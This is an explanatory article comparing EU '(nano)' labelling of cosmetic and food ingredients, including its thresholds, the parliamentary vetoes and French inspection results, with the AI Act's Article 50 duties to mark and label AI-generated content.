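# The EU's "(nano)" ingredient label as a precedent for labelling AI content

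## What the "(nano)" label requires and how to decide which ingredients need it

Since 2013 for cosmetics and 2014 for food, EU law has required producers to print "nano" in brackets after the name of every ingredient present as a nanomaterial. Article 50 of the AI Act, which began to apply in August 2026, makes companies disclose that AI made or altered a piece of content, or that people are dealing with a machine. As with nanomaterials, people often cannot see this for themselves.

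A nanomaterial has at least one dimension of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), and each EU law adds its own conditions. Particles of this size occur naturally in beach sand and milk. Manufacturers also make them deliberately, because a substance can behave differently at this size. For example, it may change colour or gain antioxidant properties, according to the European Commission's *Über die Verwendung von Nanomaterialien in kosmetischen Mitteln* (2021), a report to the EU's legislators on nanomaterials in cosmetics.

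Titanium dioxide and zinc oxide are typical nanomaterials. Both block ultraviolet light, and in nano form they do so without leaving a thick white film on the skin, so sunscreen is the most common type of cosmetic containing nanomaterials. Carbon black, a pigment, colours make-up. In food, silicon dioxide is an anti-caking agent, which keeps powders from clumping, and iron oxides are colourants. The small particle size that makes these materials useful may also create hazards that the coarser form of the same substance lacks, so they are treated separately. Between 2013 and 2020, companies notified the Commission of 37,647 products containing nanomaterials, about 1.5% of all new cosmetics.

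### The duties in each law

Article 19(1)(g) of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1223/2009* (2009) requires the company legally responsible for a cosmetic product to print a list of the product's ingredients, in descending order of weight, with "(nano)" after the name of each one present as a nanomaterial. A sunscreen's list might include "Titanium Dioxide (nano)", for example. The requirement has applied since 11 July 2013. It is in the regulation's chapter on consumer information, while the regulation as a whole aims to ensure a working internal market and a high level of health protection.

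The food rule is nearly identical. Article 18 of Regulation (EU) No 1169/2011 has applied since 13 December 2014 and requires the word "nano" in brackets after the name of any ingredient present as an "engineered nanomaterial". The rule's purpose is "to ensure consumer information", according to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 1363/2013*, the European Commission's failed attempt to redefine that term, and nothing in the rule makes the label a warning.

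Regulation (EU) No 528/2012 sets a similar rule for biocidal products, such as disinfectants and insect repellents. Their labels must name any nanomaterials, with "nano" in brackets, and state any specific related risks. Cosmetics and food labels carry the word "nano" without this risk information.

In cosmetics, the label is only one of several controls on the same ingredient. A qualified assessor must complete a safety assessment before any cosmetic goes on sale. The responsible company must notify the Commission of every product and state whether it contains nanomaterials. For most nanomaterials, it must send a further notification six months before sale, giving the particle size, yearly quantity and toxicological profile. Colourants, preservatives and UV filters need authorisation instead, so a company may use them only if the regulation's annexes list them. In 2021 those annexes listed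 five nanomaterials: carbon black and four UV filters.

An authorised UV filter has been through expert review, but a nanomaterial that a company has only notified may go on sale once the six months are up, even if nobody has finished assessing it. Between 2015 and 2020, the EU's scientific committee on consumer safety could reach no conclusion in seven of its ten opinions on notified nanomaterials because data were missing. Both kinds of ingredient carry the same "(nano)" label, so shoppers cannot tell from it which ones experts have cleared.

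A package of amendments called Omnibus VI changes when companies must notify cosmetics with nanomaterials. Under the deal of June 2026, announced in the European Parliament's *Chemicals*, they must still do so before putting the products on sale, but no longer six months ahead. The Commission had wanted to abolish this notification, but Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, insisted on keeping it, according to the National Law Review's *Chemicals Omnibus VI* (2026). Parliament adopted the text on 22 October 2026 by 477 votes to 59, according to Premium Beauty News' *EU* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026) reports that the Council followed in November, and that the text is due to be published in the Official Journal by the end of the year and to enter into force 20 days later.

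### Deciding whether an ingredient counts

A manufacturer deciding whether a powder's name needs the "(nano)" label can start with size. Under the cosmetics definition, the powder meets the size criterion if it has "one or more external dimensions, or an internal structure" between 1 and 100 nanometres. One dimension is enough, so a flake 20 nanometres thick meets it however wide the flake is.

Food law takes its definition from Regulation (EU) 2015/2283 on novel foods. The wording, reproduced in the University of Reading's *Food Labelling in the UK*, is looser. It covers dimensions "of the order of 100 nm or less", with no lower limit, and includes larger clumps if they keep properties characteristic of the nanoscale. The inclusion of clumps matters for silicon dioxide, whose tiny primary particles are usually fused into bigger aggregates.

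The next condition applies to cosmetics but not to food. The material must be insoluble or biopersistent, meaning that the body does not readily break it down or clear it. A substance that dissolves and does not persist in the body needs no label, however small its particles are.

Both laws also require that the material was made on purpose. The cosmetics text uses the phrase "intentionally manufactured" and the food text "intentionally produced". This excludes the natural particles in milk, but ground materials are harder to classify. A mill that reduces a pigment to particles of a few micrometres will also produce some dust below 100 nanometres, which the miller may not want or know about. The European Commission conceded in 2021 that laboratory analysis alone can hardly settle whether particles were made intentionally, since intention cannot be reduced to an objective and measurable fact.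 An inspector can measure the particles with a microscope, but has to rely on the manufacturer's specifications, correspondence or word to determine whether they were made on purpose.

Real powders contain particles of many sizes, but neither the cosmetics nor the food definition sets a minimum share of particles, by count, that must be nano-sized. The European Commission observed that the cosmetics definition, read literally, could apply if a laboratory found a single particle between 1 and 100 nanometres. Some scholars have responded that the definition implicitly requires a significant share. In 2019, the EU's scientific committee advised applicants to use a 50% threshold when assessing safety.

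An ingredient can pass all of these tests and still need no "(nano)" label in food, because the label follows a name in the ingredient list and Article 20 of Regulation 1169/2011 exempts some substances from that list. One exemption covers additives that enter a food only through one of its ingredients and have no function in the finished product. For example, silicon dioxide that kept a spice mix flowing may have no function in a sausage that contains the spices. The other covers processing aids, which manufacturers use during production and which may leave residues that have no technological effect on the final food. Anyone who finds unlabelled nanoparticles in a food must therefore rule out both exemptions before calling it a breach. Cosmetics law has a narrower exemption, for impurities in raw materials and for technical materials that are no longer present in the final product.

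### Four versions of the threshold

In 2011 the Commission tried to supply the missing threshold by recommending a definition of nanomaterials for EU law in general. It set the threshold at 50% of particles by count and dropped the requirement that the material be made intentionally, so natural and incidental particles also qualify. The recommendation is not binding by itself. REACH, the EU's general chemicals regulation, uses this definition, and the biocides regulation has the same 50% threshold, but the cosmetics and food laws kept their own wording. The Commission kept the 50% threshold when it revised the recommendation in 2022.

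The DGCCRF, the French consumer protection and anti-fraud authority, applies a different cut-off, 10%, according to the European Parliament's *Motion for a resolution on the Commission delegated regulation* (2024). In practice this is a tolerance, and inspectors pursue an ingredient only when its nano share is above that level. When DGCCRF officials presented a market survey in March 2018, many in the cosmetics trade worried about the level at which the authority considered labelling mandatory, CosmeticOBS's *Nano labelling in cosmetics* (2018) reported. Its headline gave the two possible levels as 50% and 10%.

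| Rule | Size | Solubility or persistence | Origin | Minimum share of particles by count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetics law | 1 to 100 nm, outside or inside | Insoluble or biopersistent | Intentionally manufactured | None stated |
| Food law | About 100 nm or less, plus larger clumps with nanoscale properties | No condition | Intentionally produced | None stated |
| Commission recommendation of 2011 | 1 to 100 nm, outside | No condition | Natural, incidental or manufactured | 50% |
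| French inspections | As in the law concerned | As in the law concerned | As in the law concerned | 10% tolerance |

The same substance can be a nanomaterial under one law but not under another. An intentionally manufactured, insoluble pigment with 20% of its particles in the nano range meets the definition in the cosmetics regulation but not the one in REACH. A powder with 60% of its particles in that range, purely as an accidental result of milling, is a nanomaterial under REACH but arguably not under the cosmetics regulation.

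Companies and authorities seem to have read the cosmetics definition differently. Among the five countries with the most notifications, products with nanomaterials made up 5.0% of the total in France and 0.8% in Spain. The European Commission thought differences in applying the definition could plausibly explain the spread, but the figures cannot prove this because national industries also make different products. The Commission's catalogue of nanomaterials in cosmetics also points to uncertainty about the definition, which can produce too many declarations as well as too few. The catalogue shrank from 43 entries in the 2017 edition to 29 in 2019, largely because many of the earlier notifications had been mistaken or precautionary. The first edition listed twelve nanomaterials as colourants, when the law allowed only one.

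### Why the counting rule matters

All these thresholds count particles and ignore weight, and the two measures can give wildly different pictures of the same powder. Take 1,000 solid spheres of one substance, 900 of them 50 nanometres across and 100 of them 500 nanometres across. By number the powder is 90% nano. The mass of a sphere grows with the cube of its diameter, so each large sphere, ten times as wide, weighs as much as 1,000 small ones. The 100 large spheres weigh as much as 100,000 small ones, and the 900 actual small ones add

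900 ÷ (900 + 100,000) ≈ 0.9%

of the total mass. A chemist who weighed the fractions would call the powder almost entirely coarse. Under any of the thresholds above it is a nanomaterial.

Counting particles makes sense if the concern is what very small ones do in the body, since a tiny weight of them can include an enormous number. But it also makes the result depend on particles that add almost nothing to the weight of the ingredient, which manufacturers buy and measure by the kilogram.

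If three batches of an ingredient meet all the other conditions and have 30%, 49% and 51% of their particles in the nano range, only the 51% batch needs the label under a 50% rule. All three need it under the 10% rule, as they would under a literal reading of the cosmetics text. If the batches consist of the same two sizes of sphere as before, the nano share of mass differs by less than 0.01 percentage points between the 49% and 51% batches. Ordinary variation between production runs or laboratories could therefore move an ingredient across the 50% threshold. A supplier could also adjust the process slightly so that the product no longer needs the label.

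Every threshold creates borderline cases like this. Lowering it to 10% would move them to 9% and 11%, but it would also reduce how much nano material can go unlabelled. Under a 50% rule, an ingredient can be nearly half nano by particle count and carry no label. With no threshold, producers of almost any insoluble powder would have reason to worry that a single stray nanoparticle would require the label, and a label on nearly every powder would do little to help shoppers choose.

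### Parliament's two objections to the food definition

The Commission has twice tried to write the 50% threshold into food law, and Parliament has blocked it both times. The first attempt was a delegated regulation in December 2013. The Commission adopts such regulations under powers the legislators have given it, and Parliament can veto them. This one combined the 50% threshold with an exemption for every food additive already on the EU's approved lists.

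The main dispute was over the exemption. The European Commission argued that "nano" after a familiar additive might confuse consumers by suggesting something new, when people had been eating the additive in that form for decades. It preferred to consider any need for labels as the European Food Safety Authority re-evaluated each additive. The re-evaluation schedule, which included titanium dioxide, iron oxides, silver, gold and silicon dioxide, then ran to the end of 2018 for some additives that could be in nano form. The Commission also accepted that the threshold might later change to a figure between 1% and 50%, if detection methods improved and health concerns warranted it.

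Parliament rejected the measure on 12 March 2014 by 402 votes to 258, with 14 abstentions. According to the European Parliament's *Provision of food information to consumers*, members objected that additives were the very ingredients likely to be nano, so the exemption would cancel the labelling duty where it mattered. They called the Commission's worry about confusion "erroneous and irrelevant", since the law required a label on all engineered nanomaterials, whether old or new. They also objected to handling the label through safety reviews, which confused an additive's safety with the consumer's right to know that it is there. Carl Schlyter, the Swedish Green who led Parliament's scrutiny, said in a European Parliament press release that consumers "have the right to know and make their own choice."

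Parliament had the better case on the text of the law. Researchers could have tested the Commission's claim about confusion by asking shoppers what they take the word "nano" to mean. But even evidence of confusion would have been a reason to amend the legislation, and could hardly justify using a definition to strip the labelling duty of its effect.

Ten years later the Commission issued a new delegated regulation, dated 14 March 2024. It replaced "intentionally produced" with "manufactured", so that inspectors would not have to establish intention. It limited the definition to solid particles, which excluded emulsion droplets and liposomes (tiny fatty capsules), and kept the 50% threshold. The Commission argued that objective criteria would end disputes over interpretation and that the change would affect only "a very limited number of materials".

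Parliament objected again on 24 April 2024, by 388 votes to 188 with 47 abstentions (HowTheyVote.eu, *Objection pursuant to Rule 111(3)*, 2024). The objection needed a majority of all members, not just of those present. The legislative tracker Parltrack (2024) lists the act as rejected, with a Commission response dated 29 August 2024. The veto left in place the older food definition, which has no threshold.

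This time the argument was mostly about the 50% threshold. The European Parliament called it arbitrary and less protective than the interpretation already used in France, where inspectors worked with 10%. Parliament could cite the European Food Safety Authority, which had recommended considering a lower threshold for food, such as 10%, because of uncertainties about safety. It could also cite ANSES, the French health and safety agency, which had found in 2023 that the 50% threshold "is not based on sound scientific arguments". Parliament reasoned that the French inspectors' practice showed that compliance with a 10% threshold could be checked.

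These are good reasons to doubt the 50% threshold, but they give less support for 10%. The food safety authority had offered 10% only as an example and a precaution, and no one derived it from a known point at which particles become harmful. A small number of materials can also be present in many foods. ANSES had listed 37 nano-substances in more than 900 food products. Iron oxide (the colouring E172), which occurs in dairy products, baked goods and some breakfast cereals, may have a nano share below 50%. Under the Commission's text, batches below 50% would have lost the label permanently.

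In its resolution, Parliament also blamed the lack of adequate labels primarily on weak enforcement of the existing rule, rather than on unclear wording. Consumer groups in France, Germany, Belgium, Italy and Spain had repeatedly found additives with a significant share of nanoparticles in food.

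## Checking whether nano ingredients are labelled

To enforce the label, an inspector has to find out what a product contains and compare that with its ingredient list. The DGCCRF starts with the company's documents. For cosmetics, according to CosmeticOBS's *DGCCRF inspections for 2024–2025* (2026), DGCCRF inspectors check the printed ingredient list, the notification to the Commission and whether the safety report takes the nano form into account. They also compare the concentration and particle size on file with the legal limits. They then test samples for nanomaterials that are unauthorised or don't meet the legal conditions.

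The company's documents can reveal a missing label if they describe the ingredient as nano. If they wrongly describe it as coarse, only laboratory testing can find the error.

### How laboratories find nanoparticles

The reference method is electron microscopy. Analysts measure individual particles in the images and calculate what share are smaller than 100 nanometres. An image shows a particle's size and shape but does not identify the substance, so the laboratory adds an elemental analysis. The electron beam makes each particle give off X-rays, whose energies depend on the elements in it. A 60-nanometre particle with the X-ray signal of titanium is probably titanium dioxide.

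Finished products are harder to test than raw powders. Contado (2015) explains in *Nanomaterials in consumer products* that the particles are usually present at low concentrations, and that the surrounding food or cream is often incompatible with the instruments.

The thresholds require counting particles, which few techniques other than electron microscopy do. *Benchmarking the ACEnano Toolbox for Characterisation of Nanoparticle Size and Concentration* lists only two common ones, particle tracking and single-particle mass spectrometry. In single-particle mass spectrometry, particles enter a hot plasma one at a time, and the strength of each signal indicates the particle's size. In *Particle size analysis of pristine food-grade titanium dioxide and E 171*, several laboratories tried this method as a quick screen for titanium dioxide in sweets, with electron microscopy for confirmation.

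Detcheverry and Nouvellon (2022), in *Searching for [nanos] in everyday products*, point out that cheaper methods can produce false "non-nano" certificates. AVICENN, a French association that monitors nanomaterials and campaigns for more openness about them, produced the report. One cheaper method, laser diffraction, estimates size from the way particles scatter a laser beam, and it can miss particles below 100 nanometres. Another, dynamic light scattering, estimates size from how fast particles jiggle in a liquid. Clumped particles move together, so a cluster of 30-nanometre particles may register as one 300-nanometre particle.

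These methods are still useful for a first screening. An EU research project included dynamic light scattering among its tools for this purpose, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research results. But a "coarse" result from such a screen should not be treated as final.

Results can also conflict when laboratories test different things. AVICENN's laboratory found silver nanoparticles in a Signal children's toothbrush. Unilever, which owns the brand, had another laboratory test the silver ingredient, and that laboratory concluded it was not a nanomaterial. Detcheverry and Nouvellon suspect that the second laboratory tested the raw ingredient and not the finished brush, but Unilever did not answer their questions about the method.

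### What the French checks found

The DGCCRF began its food checks in 2016 with products that an association had already sent to a laboratory, according to a ministerial answer published by the French National Assembly. In *Présence de nanoparticules dans les produits alimentaires*, the left-wing member of parliament Jean-Luc Mélenchon (2017) wrote that tests in November 2017 found unlabelled nanoparticles in 16 of 19 foods. This share cannot be applied to food in general, because a search that starts with suspect products will find many breaches.

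In January 2018 the authority published results for a larger sample. It found nanoparticles in 35 of 40 cosmetics and 29 of 74 foods, but only one product declared all its nanomaterials, according to *Sélection et synthèse d'informations sur l'actualité des nanomatériaux* (2018), a bulletin from Ineris, the French institute for industrial risks. The foods included sweets, cake decorations and spices, where nano additives are common.

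*French Inspectors Uncover Mislabeling of Nano Ingredients in Cosmetics*, a consultancy article about the same checks, reports that the 40 cosmetics were mascaras and eyeliners. Eight of them failed to label carbon black correctly, and 33 contained other unlisted nanoparticles, such as titanium dioxide, silicon dioxide and iron oxides. These counts add up to 41, but only 35 products contained any nanoparticles, so at least six must have had both problems. The figure of eight makes the results seem much milder on its own because it covers only carbon black.

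In July 2018 the head of the DGCCRF, Virginie Beaumeunier, testified under oath that, in an updated count, 31 of 80 foods contained ingredients with nanoparticles (Assemblée nationale, *Commission d'enquête sur l'alimentation industrielle*, 2018). In nearly seven out of ten of these cases the whole ingredient was in nano form, usually without a label. An ingredient entirely in nano form exceeds every threshold in dispute. Finding nanoparticles does not by itself prove a breach, however, and the DGCCRF was still asking manufacturers why the particles were there.

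Later checks make it easier to tell missing labels from other faults. In 2019 the authority inspected nearly 70 businesses and analysed 30 products or ingredients, CosmeticOBS reported. Three sunscreens contained permitted nano UV filters but lacked the label. Nine other products, mostly make-up, contained unauthorised nanomaterials, and the companies withdrew them.

The economy ministry gave the 2021 results in its reply to a question from the member of parliament Karl Olive, *Mieux contrôler et encadrer l'usage des nanoparticules* (2023). Of 13 sun products, one complied and one had unlabelled nano filters. The other 11 contained titanium dioxide, which EU law allows as a nano UV filter, but its particles were below the minimum median size. A shopper could not have learned this from a correct "(nano)" label. Of 11 other cosmetics, five complied and six contained either unauthorised nanomaterials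 or unlabelled nano silica. The ministry did not say how many had each fault.

The 2021 checks focused on products that already carried the nano label, according to Detcheverry and Nouvellon. This made the checks a reasonable test of whether declared ingredients met the rules, but a poor way to find undeclared ones.

In 2024 the DGCCRF took sole charge of cosmetics checks, which it had shared with the French medicines agency, ANSM (DGCCRF, 2026). That year's nano survey covered only carbon black. Inspectors visited 31 businesses, found irregularities at 23% of them, and issued six orders to comply and one warning. CosmeticOBS reported that the faults included missing labels and notifications.

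The two figures, 35 of 40 cosmetics and 23%, measure different things, so the drop between them doesn't show progress. The first counts eye make-up containing any nanoparticles, while the second counts businesses, including pigment makers and wholesalers, that broke any of several rules on a single authorised pigment. None of the French checks used a random sample of the whole market, so nobody can use them to calculate how often companies leave off a legally required label.

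### AVICENN's tests of unlabelled products

To look for undeclared nanomaterials, AVICENN chose 23 widely sold products that had no nano label but seemed likely to contain well-studied nanoparticles. LNE, the French national metrology laboratory, tested them and found nanoparticles in 20. Detcheverry and Nouvellon acknowledge that the sample is not representative. It also included a paint and a medicine, which need no nano label.

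The six cosmetics are more informative, because the laboratory measured how much of their colourants was in nano form. All six contained nano titanium dioxide, and some also contained nano iron oxides.

| Product | Nano share of titanium dioxide | Nano share of iron oxides | Any measured share above 10%? | Any measured share above 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L'Oréal face powder | 100% | Found, share not given | Yes | Yes |
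| L'Oréal hair colouring spray | About 40% | 75% | Yes | Yes |
| Snazaroo children's make-up | About 40% | None reported | Yes | No |
| Nivea face cream | About 25% | 85% | Yes | Yes |
| Labello lip balm | About 25% | 63% | Yes | Yes |
| Dark and Lovely children's hair relaxer | About 25% | None reported | Yes | No |

For titanium dioxide alone, the choice of threshold changes the result for five of the six products. All six exceed the French tolerance of 10%, but only the face powder exceeds 50%. Three of the others exceed 50% because of their iron oxides, so a 50% threshold would clear only two of the six products.

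### Checks in other member states

Official results from outside France are scarce. Austria's food and health safety agency, AGES, reviewed the documents for 13 cosmetics and objected to five, according to its *Nanomaterials in cosmetic products*. Three had no safety report available, and two contained nano colourants that the law does not permit. Because the review relied on companies' documents, it could not have caught a nano ingredient that those documents described as non-nano.

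Beaumeunier said in 2018 that France had shared its methods and results with other national authorities so they could run similar checks. In 2022, Detcheverry and Nouvellon wrote that only the French authorities enforced the cosmetics definition without a 50% threshold. France also depends to some extent on other EU countries. Companies based there had put several of the faulty products of 2021 on the market, and the DGCCRF had to send the companies requests and inform their national authorities.

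### Why labels are missing

Companies often blame the definition. L'Oréal told AVICENN that it applied the 50% threshold, as did the Commission, the other member states and "the entire cosmetics industry". Some cosmetics companies also take "intentionally manufactured" to mean "intentionally nano-sized", which would exempt a deliberately made pigment if its smallest particles were a by-product. The French authorities reject this reading and set out their own in a public note, announced by ANSM (2021). COSMED, which represents smaller cosmetics companies, interprets the rules much as the authorities do.

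The dispute could explain why an ingredient that is 25% or 40% nano has no label, but not why an entirely nano ingredient has none. The consumer association UFC-Que Choisir tested 16 foods and cosmetics and found nanoparticles in all of them, but only three had the label. In six products, including a dried soup and a spice mix, the additive or ingredient was entirely nano (*Nanoparticules dissimulées*, 2018). The association filed complaints against nine manufacturers.

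One of them, Avène, replied that its lip balm contained no nanomaterial as defined in EU cosmetics law and cited certificates from its suppliers. UFC-Que Choisir's laboratory had found that 100% of the titanium dioxide in the balm was nano, according to CosmeticOBS's *Undeclared nanos* (2018). A certificate based on an unsuitable method could produce this conflict. The DGCCRF's 2019 checks also found shortcomings in ingredient information, from raw material suppliers through to manufacturers. The company that sells the product is still responsible for its label, and it can pay for its own test.

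Food companies gave similar denials. The magazine *60 Millions de consommateurs* found nano titanium dioxide in all 18 sweet products it tested. It had contacted about fifteen companies, and nearly half replied, all saying that they used no nanomaterials, according to *Nanoparticules dans l'alimentation* by the member of parliament Élodie Jacquier-Laforge (2018). The nano share of the colouring ranged from 10% to 100%, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. It was 20% in M&M's, so some of the companies could have meant that their products fell below 50%, but that would not explain a denial from the maker of a product at 100%.

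In food, an exemption from the ingredient list may explain why some nano ingredients are not labelled. AVICENN found nano silica in five products whose labels did not mention silica, and in each it made up less than 1% of the weight. The ham producer Aoste said that its silica came from another additive, potassium nitrate, in which silica was permitted. If so, the ham may have complied with the law, although buyers could not have known about the silica. Aoste promised to remove nano ingredients, additives and processing aids from its products.

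Many cosmetics companies have a simpler reason to leave out the label. EU law allows titanium dioxide and iron oxides as colourants, but not in nano form, so a company that printed "(nano)" after one of them would be disclosing an illegal use. All six AVICENN cosmetics and the nine products withdrawn after the 2019 checks were in this position. The DGCCRF has asked trade federations to submit safety dossiers so that the EU can consider authorising the nano forms. This explanation does not cover sunscreens with permitted filters or mascaras with carbon black, whose makers could have added the label without admitting to an illegal use.

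Officials told the Assemblée nationale in 2018 that misleading commercial practices carried up to two years in prison and a fine of €300,000. For a company, the fine could be five times as high or reach 10% of turnover. The DGCCRF usually orders a company to correct the label by a deadline, and penalises it only if it misses that deadline. According to the DGCCRF, a 2018 law also spares first-time offenders an administrative fine if they acted in good faith and corrected the fault. There are exceptions for public health rules and for penalties that EU law requires.

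The reported outcomes of the 2021 and 2024 nano checks include no fines. The authority does fine companies in other fields. Across all its work in 2024, it issued more than 2,300 fines, worth over €90 million in total. A company that expects only an order to reprint its packaging loses little by waiting for an inspector before correcting its labels. In 2017 Mélenchon complained in a question to the government that the authority was choosing discussion over prosecution, and the government never answered.

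The European Parliament therefore has good grounds for calling weak enforcement the main failing, at least for permitted ingredients that are wholly nano. French inspectors have shown that they can find these ingredients, but they have tested only a few dozen products at a time. Enforcement will be harder for ingredients between 10% and 50% nano, as long as companies can point out that the Commission favours the 50% threshold. If inspectors pursued every unauthorised colourant, companies would have to reformulate their products or obtain authorisation, and the label would appear only if they obtained authorisation.

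## The same steps under Article 50 of the AI Act

The nano labelling rule imposes one duty on one company, while Article 50 of the AI Act divides four duties between providers and deployers. Providers put an AI system on the market under their own name, and deployers use one professionally. The article's fifth paragraph governs how and when people must get the information. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret the duties as follows.

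| Paragraph | Who must act | Duty | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Provider | Design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI | Cases where this is obvious; some law enforcement systems |
| 50(2) | Provider | Put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated or AI-altered audio, images, video and text, and make the AI origin detectable | Standard editing; changes that do not substantially alter the input; some law enforcement systems |
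| 50(3) | Deployer | Tell people when they are exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Some law enforcement systems |
| 50(4) | Deployer | Disclose deepfakes, and AI-written or AI-altered text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | Text that someone has reviewed and takes editorial responsibility for; some law enforcement uses; lighter disclosure for deepfakes in evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works |
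| 50(5) | Both | Give the information clearly and distinguishably, at the latest at the first interaction or exposure, and follow accessibility law | None |

Article 50(1) covers chatbots, voice assistants and AI agents that carry out tasks such as making bookings. An agent that contacts a restaurant must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. An employee who uses AI to help write replies to customers, then checks and sends them, does not have to mention the AI. Article 50(3) covers software that uses biometric data, such as images of faces, to infer people's emotions or sort them into groups such as age bands. A museum that uses such software could meet its duty to inform visitors by posting a notice at each entrance.

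The content duties in Articles 50(2) and 50(4) are the closest to the nano label. A provider's machine-readable mark may be either a watermark hidden in the content or metadata attached to it. The provider must also offer a way to detect the mark, and the whole solution must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Deployers cannot use this mark to meet their own disclosure duty, because people must be able to see or hear the disclosure without special tools.

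The Act defines a deepfake as an AI-generated or AI-altered image, audio recording or video that resembles an "existing" subject, such as a person, object or event, and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful".

### Dates, guidance and fines

Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. Providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output, but had to meet the other duties from August. Nobody has to label older deepfakes retroactively, but a text on a matter of public interest that AI wrote before August needs a label if it is published later without human review.

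Two non-binding documents give the details. One is the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 June. Providers who sign it commit to marking most content with both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026). The news industry standards body IPTC (2026) considers that only C2PA, an industry standard for recording a file's origin, fits the Code's description of the metadata.

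The Code also offers deployers three free icons: "AI generated", "AI modified" and a basic "AI" icon. Using them is optional and does not prove compliance. According to the European Commission (2026), 266 organisations had signed the Code by 18 November. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Their signatures are promises and don't show how well anyone is marking content.

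The second document is the Guidelines, whose content the Commission approved on 20 July. The Commission stated that they would apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages (European Commission, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026). Only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office is responsible for systems whose provider also supplies the underlying general-purpose model, and for those built into very large online platforms or search engines, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

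These maximums are a poor guide to what companies will face. French law allowed heavy penalties for misleading consumers about nano ingredients, but inspectors mostly ordered companies to correct their labels. As of early December 2026, the marking duty has applied to existing AI systems for only a few days.

### What triggers a label and who must add it

The nano label depends mainly on what an ingredient consists of. A sunscreen with nano zinc oxide needs the label wherever it is sold and whoever buys it. The machine-readable mark depends on whether an AI system generated or substantially altered the content. The visible label for deepfakes depends on this too, but also on the risk that someone will be deceived, which varies with the setting. An AI-generated picture of a castle needs no visible label in a video game but probably needs one in a travel brochure.

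According to the European Commission, deployers must judge that risk for the audience they can reasonably foresee, including any children or elderly people, rather than for an average viewer. It doesn't matter whether the deployer meant to deceive anyone, so inspectors don't have to establish intention, as they do with nanomaterials.

In cosmetics, a single company is responsible for the label, whereas for AI content the provider marks the file and the deployer adds the visible label. A company that commissions an advertisement and leaves the use of AI to its agency is not a deployer. Platforms and broadcasters that only pass on other people's content are not deployers either, although the Commission encourages them to preserve marks and labels. Private individuals have no labelling duty when they use AI for purely personal purposes.

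Article 50 is also less strict about the form of the disclosure. For nano ingredients, EU law fixes the word "nano", the brackets and the position after the ingredient's name. Deployers of AI may choose their own wording or icon, as long as people notice it at first exposure. The Commission rejects notices that people can easily overlook under normal conditions, such as those hidden in terms of use. A bracketed word in the middle of an ingredient list would probably fail that test.

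### Checking without the maker's help

A consumer group can buy a face cream and have a laboratory test it for nanoparticles without the manufacturer's cooperation. A negative result is also informative if the test method is suitable.

Someone who checks an image for a machine-readable mark depends on the provider both to have added the mark and to have made a detector available. A detected mark is good evidence that an AI system generated or altered the image, but the image may still come from AI if the detector finds none. The provider may have ignored the law, the image may predate it, later handling may have destroyed the mark, or the detector may not be able to read that system's marks. Signatories of the Code have until 2 February 2027 to make their detection solutions interoperable, according to Orrick.

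Text is harder still. The Code requires no mark on passages of fewer than 200 tokens (words or parts of words), because current watermarks do not work on them. It requires a watermark on longer plain text, even where watermarking is less reliable. But it lets providers restrict the detector to verified experts such as authorities, researchers, journalists and fact-checkers, so an ordinary reader may have no way to check the text.

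Outsiders sometimes have other evidence. A politician can deny having given a speech, and a shopper can compare a product with its picture. Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority, which can ask the company for information. But an inspector who relies on the company's own records has the same problem as the Austrian officials who reviewed only the documents for cosmetics. If the records wrongly describe the content as human-made, the review will not reveal the error.

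The two content duties can also support each other. If a realistic advertisement carries a machine-readable mark but no visible label, an inspector has a reason to ask questions. The mark doesn't prove a breach, since much marked content is not a deepfake. A laboratory finding of unlabelled nano silica in food similarly justifies questions without proving a breach.

### An AI image in an advertisement

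Suppose an advertisement for a face cream shows a photorealistic, AI-generated woman with flawless skin holding the jar. The provider of the image generator must mark the file. The advertisement also needs a visible label if the image is a deepfake.

The woman does not exist, but the European Commission reads "existing" to include people and things that could plausibly exist. Its examples of deepfakes that need the full label include a realistic synthetic influencer testing a sponsored product. On this reading, the advertisement needs a visible label because viewers could believe that a real person had used the cream. This reading stretches the word "existing", and a court could take a narrower view.

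Small changes to the image would affect whether it needs a label. If the jar is a real photograph and AI supplied only the bathroom behind it, the image needs no label as long as it does not mislead people about the product. If AI made the jar look better than it does in real life, the image needs a label. An image of a dragon applying the cream would not need one, because nobody would think the scene was real.

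If an agency made the image and decided how to use AI, the agency must add the visible label, and the cosmetics brand may have no duty under Article 50. The brand would still be responsible for printing "(nano)" on the jar.

### An AI-drafted news article

Suppose a newspaper uses a chatbot to draft a report on a town council's decision, and an editor reviews the draft before publication. The chatbot's provider must mark the text the chatbot generates, whatever the editor does later. The newspaper doesn't need to add a visible label if the review was genuine and someone holds editorial responsibility for the report.

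For a review to count as genuine, the Commission says the reviewer must have relevant knowledge and examine the substance, which includes at least checking the facts. Correcting the spelling or having another AI system review the text is not enough. The newspaper should also publish the name and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility. If someone uses AI to rewrite part of the article after the editor has approved it, the exemption no longer applies.

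The exemption covers text only. If the newspaper illustrates the article with a realistic AI-generated picture of the council meeting, the picture needs a visible label even though the same editor approved it.

Two newspapers could publish the same AI-drafted article, one with a label and one without, and both could comply with the law. No analysis of the text would show which editor had checked the facts.

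### A lightly retouched photograph

If a photographer uses AI to sharpen a portrait, correct its colours and remove red-eye and dust spots, the software need not mark the file, because all of these edits are on the Commission's list of exemptions. The portrait is not a deepfake either, because these edits hardly affect whether people would consider it authentic. Replacing the sitter's face or changing their skin colour would require a mark. It would also require a visible label if a professional publishes the result and it could mislead people.

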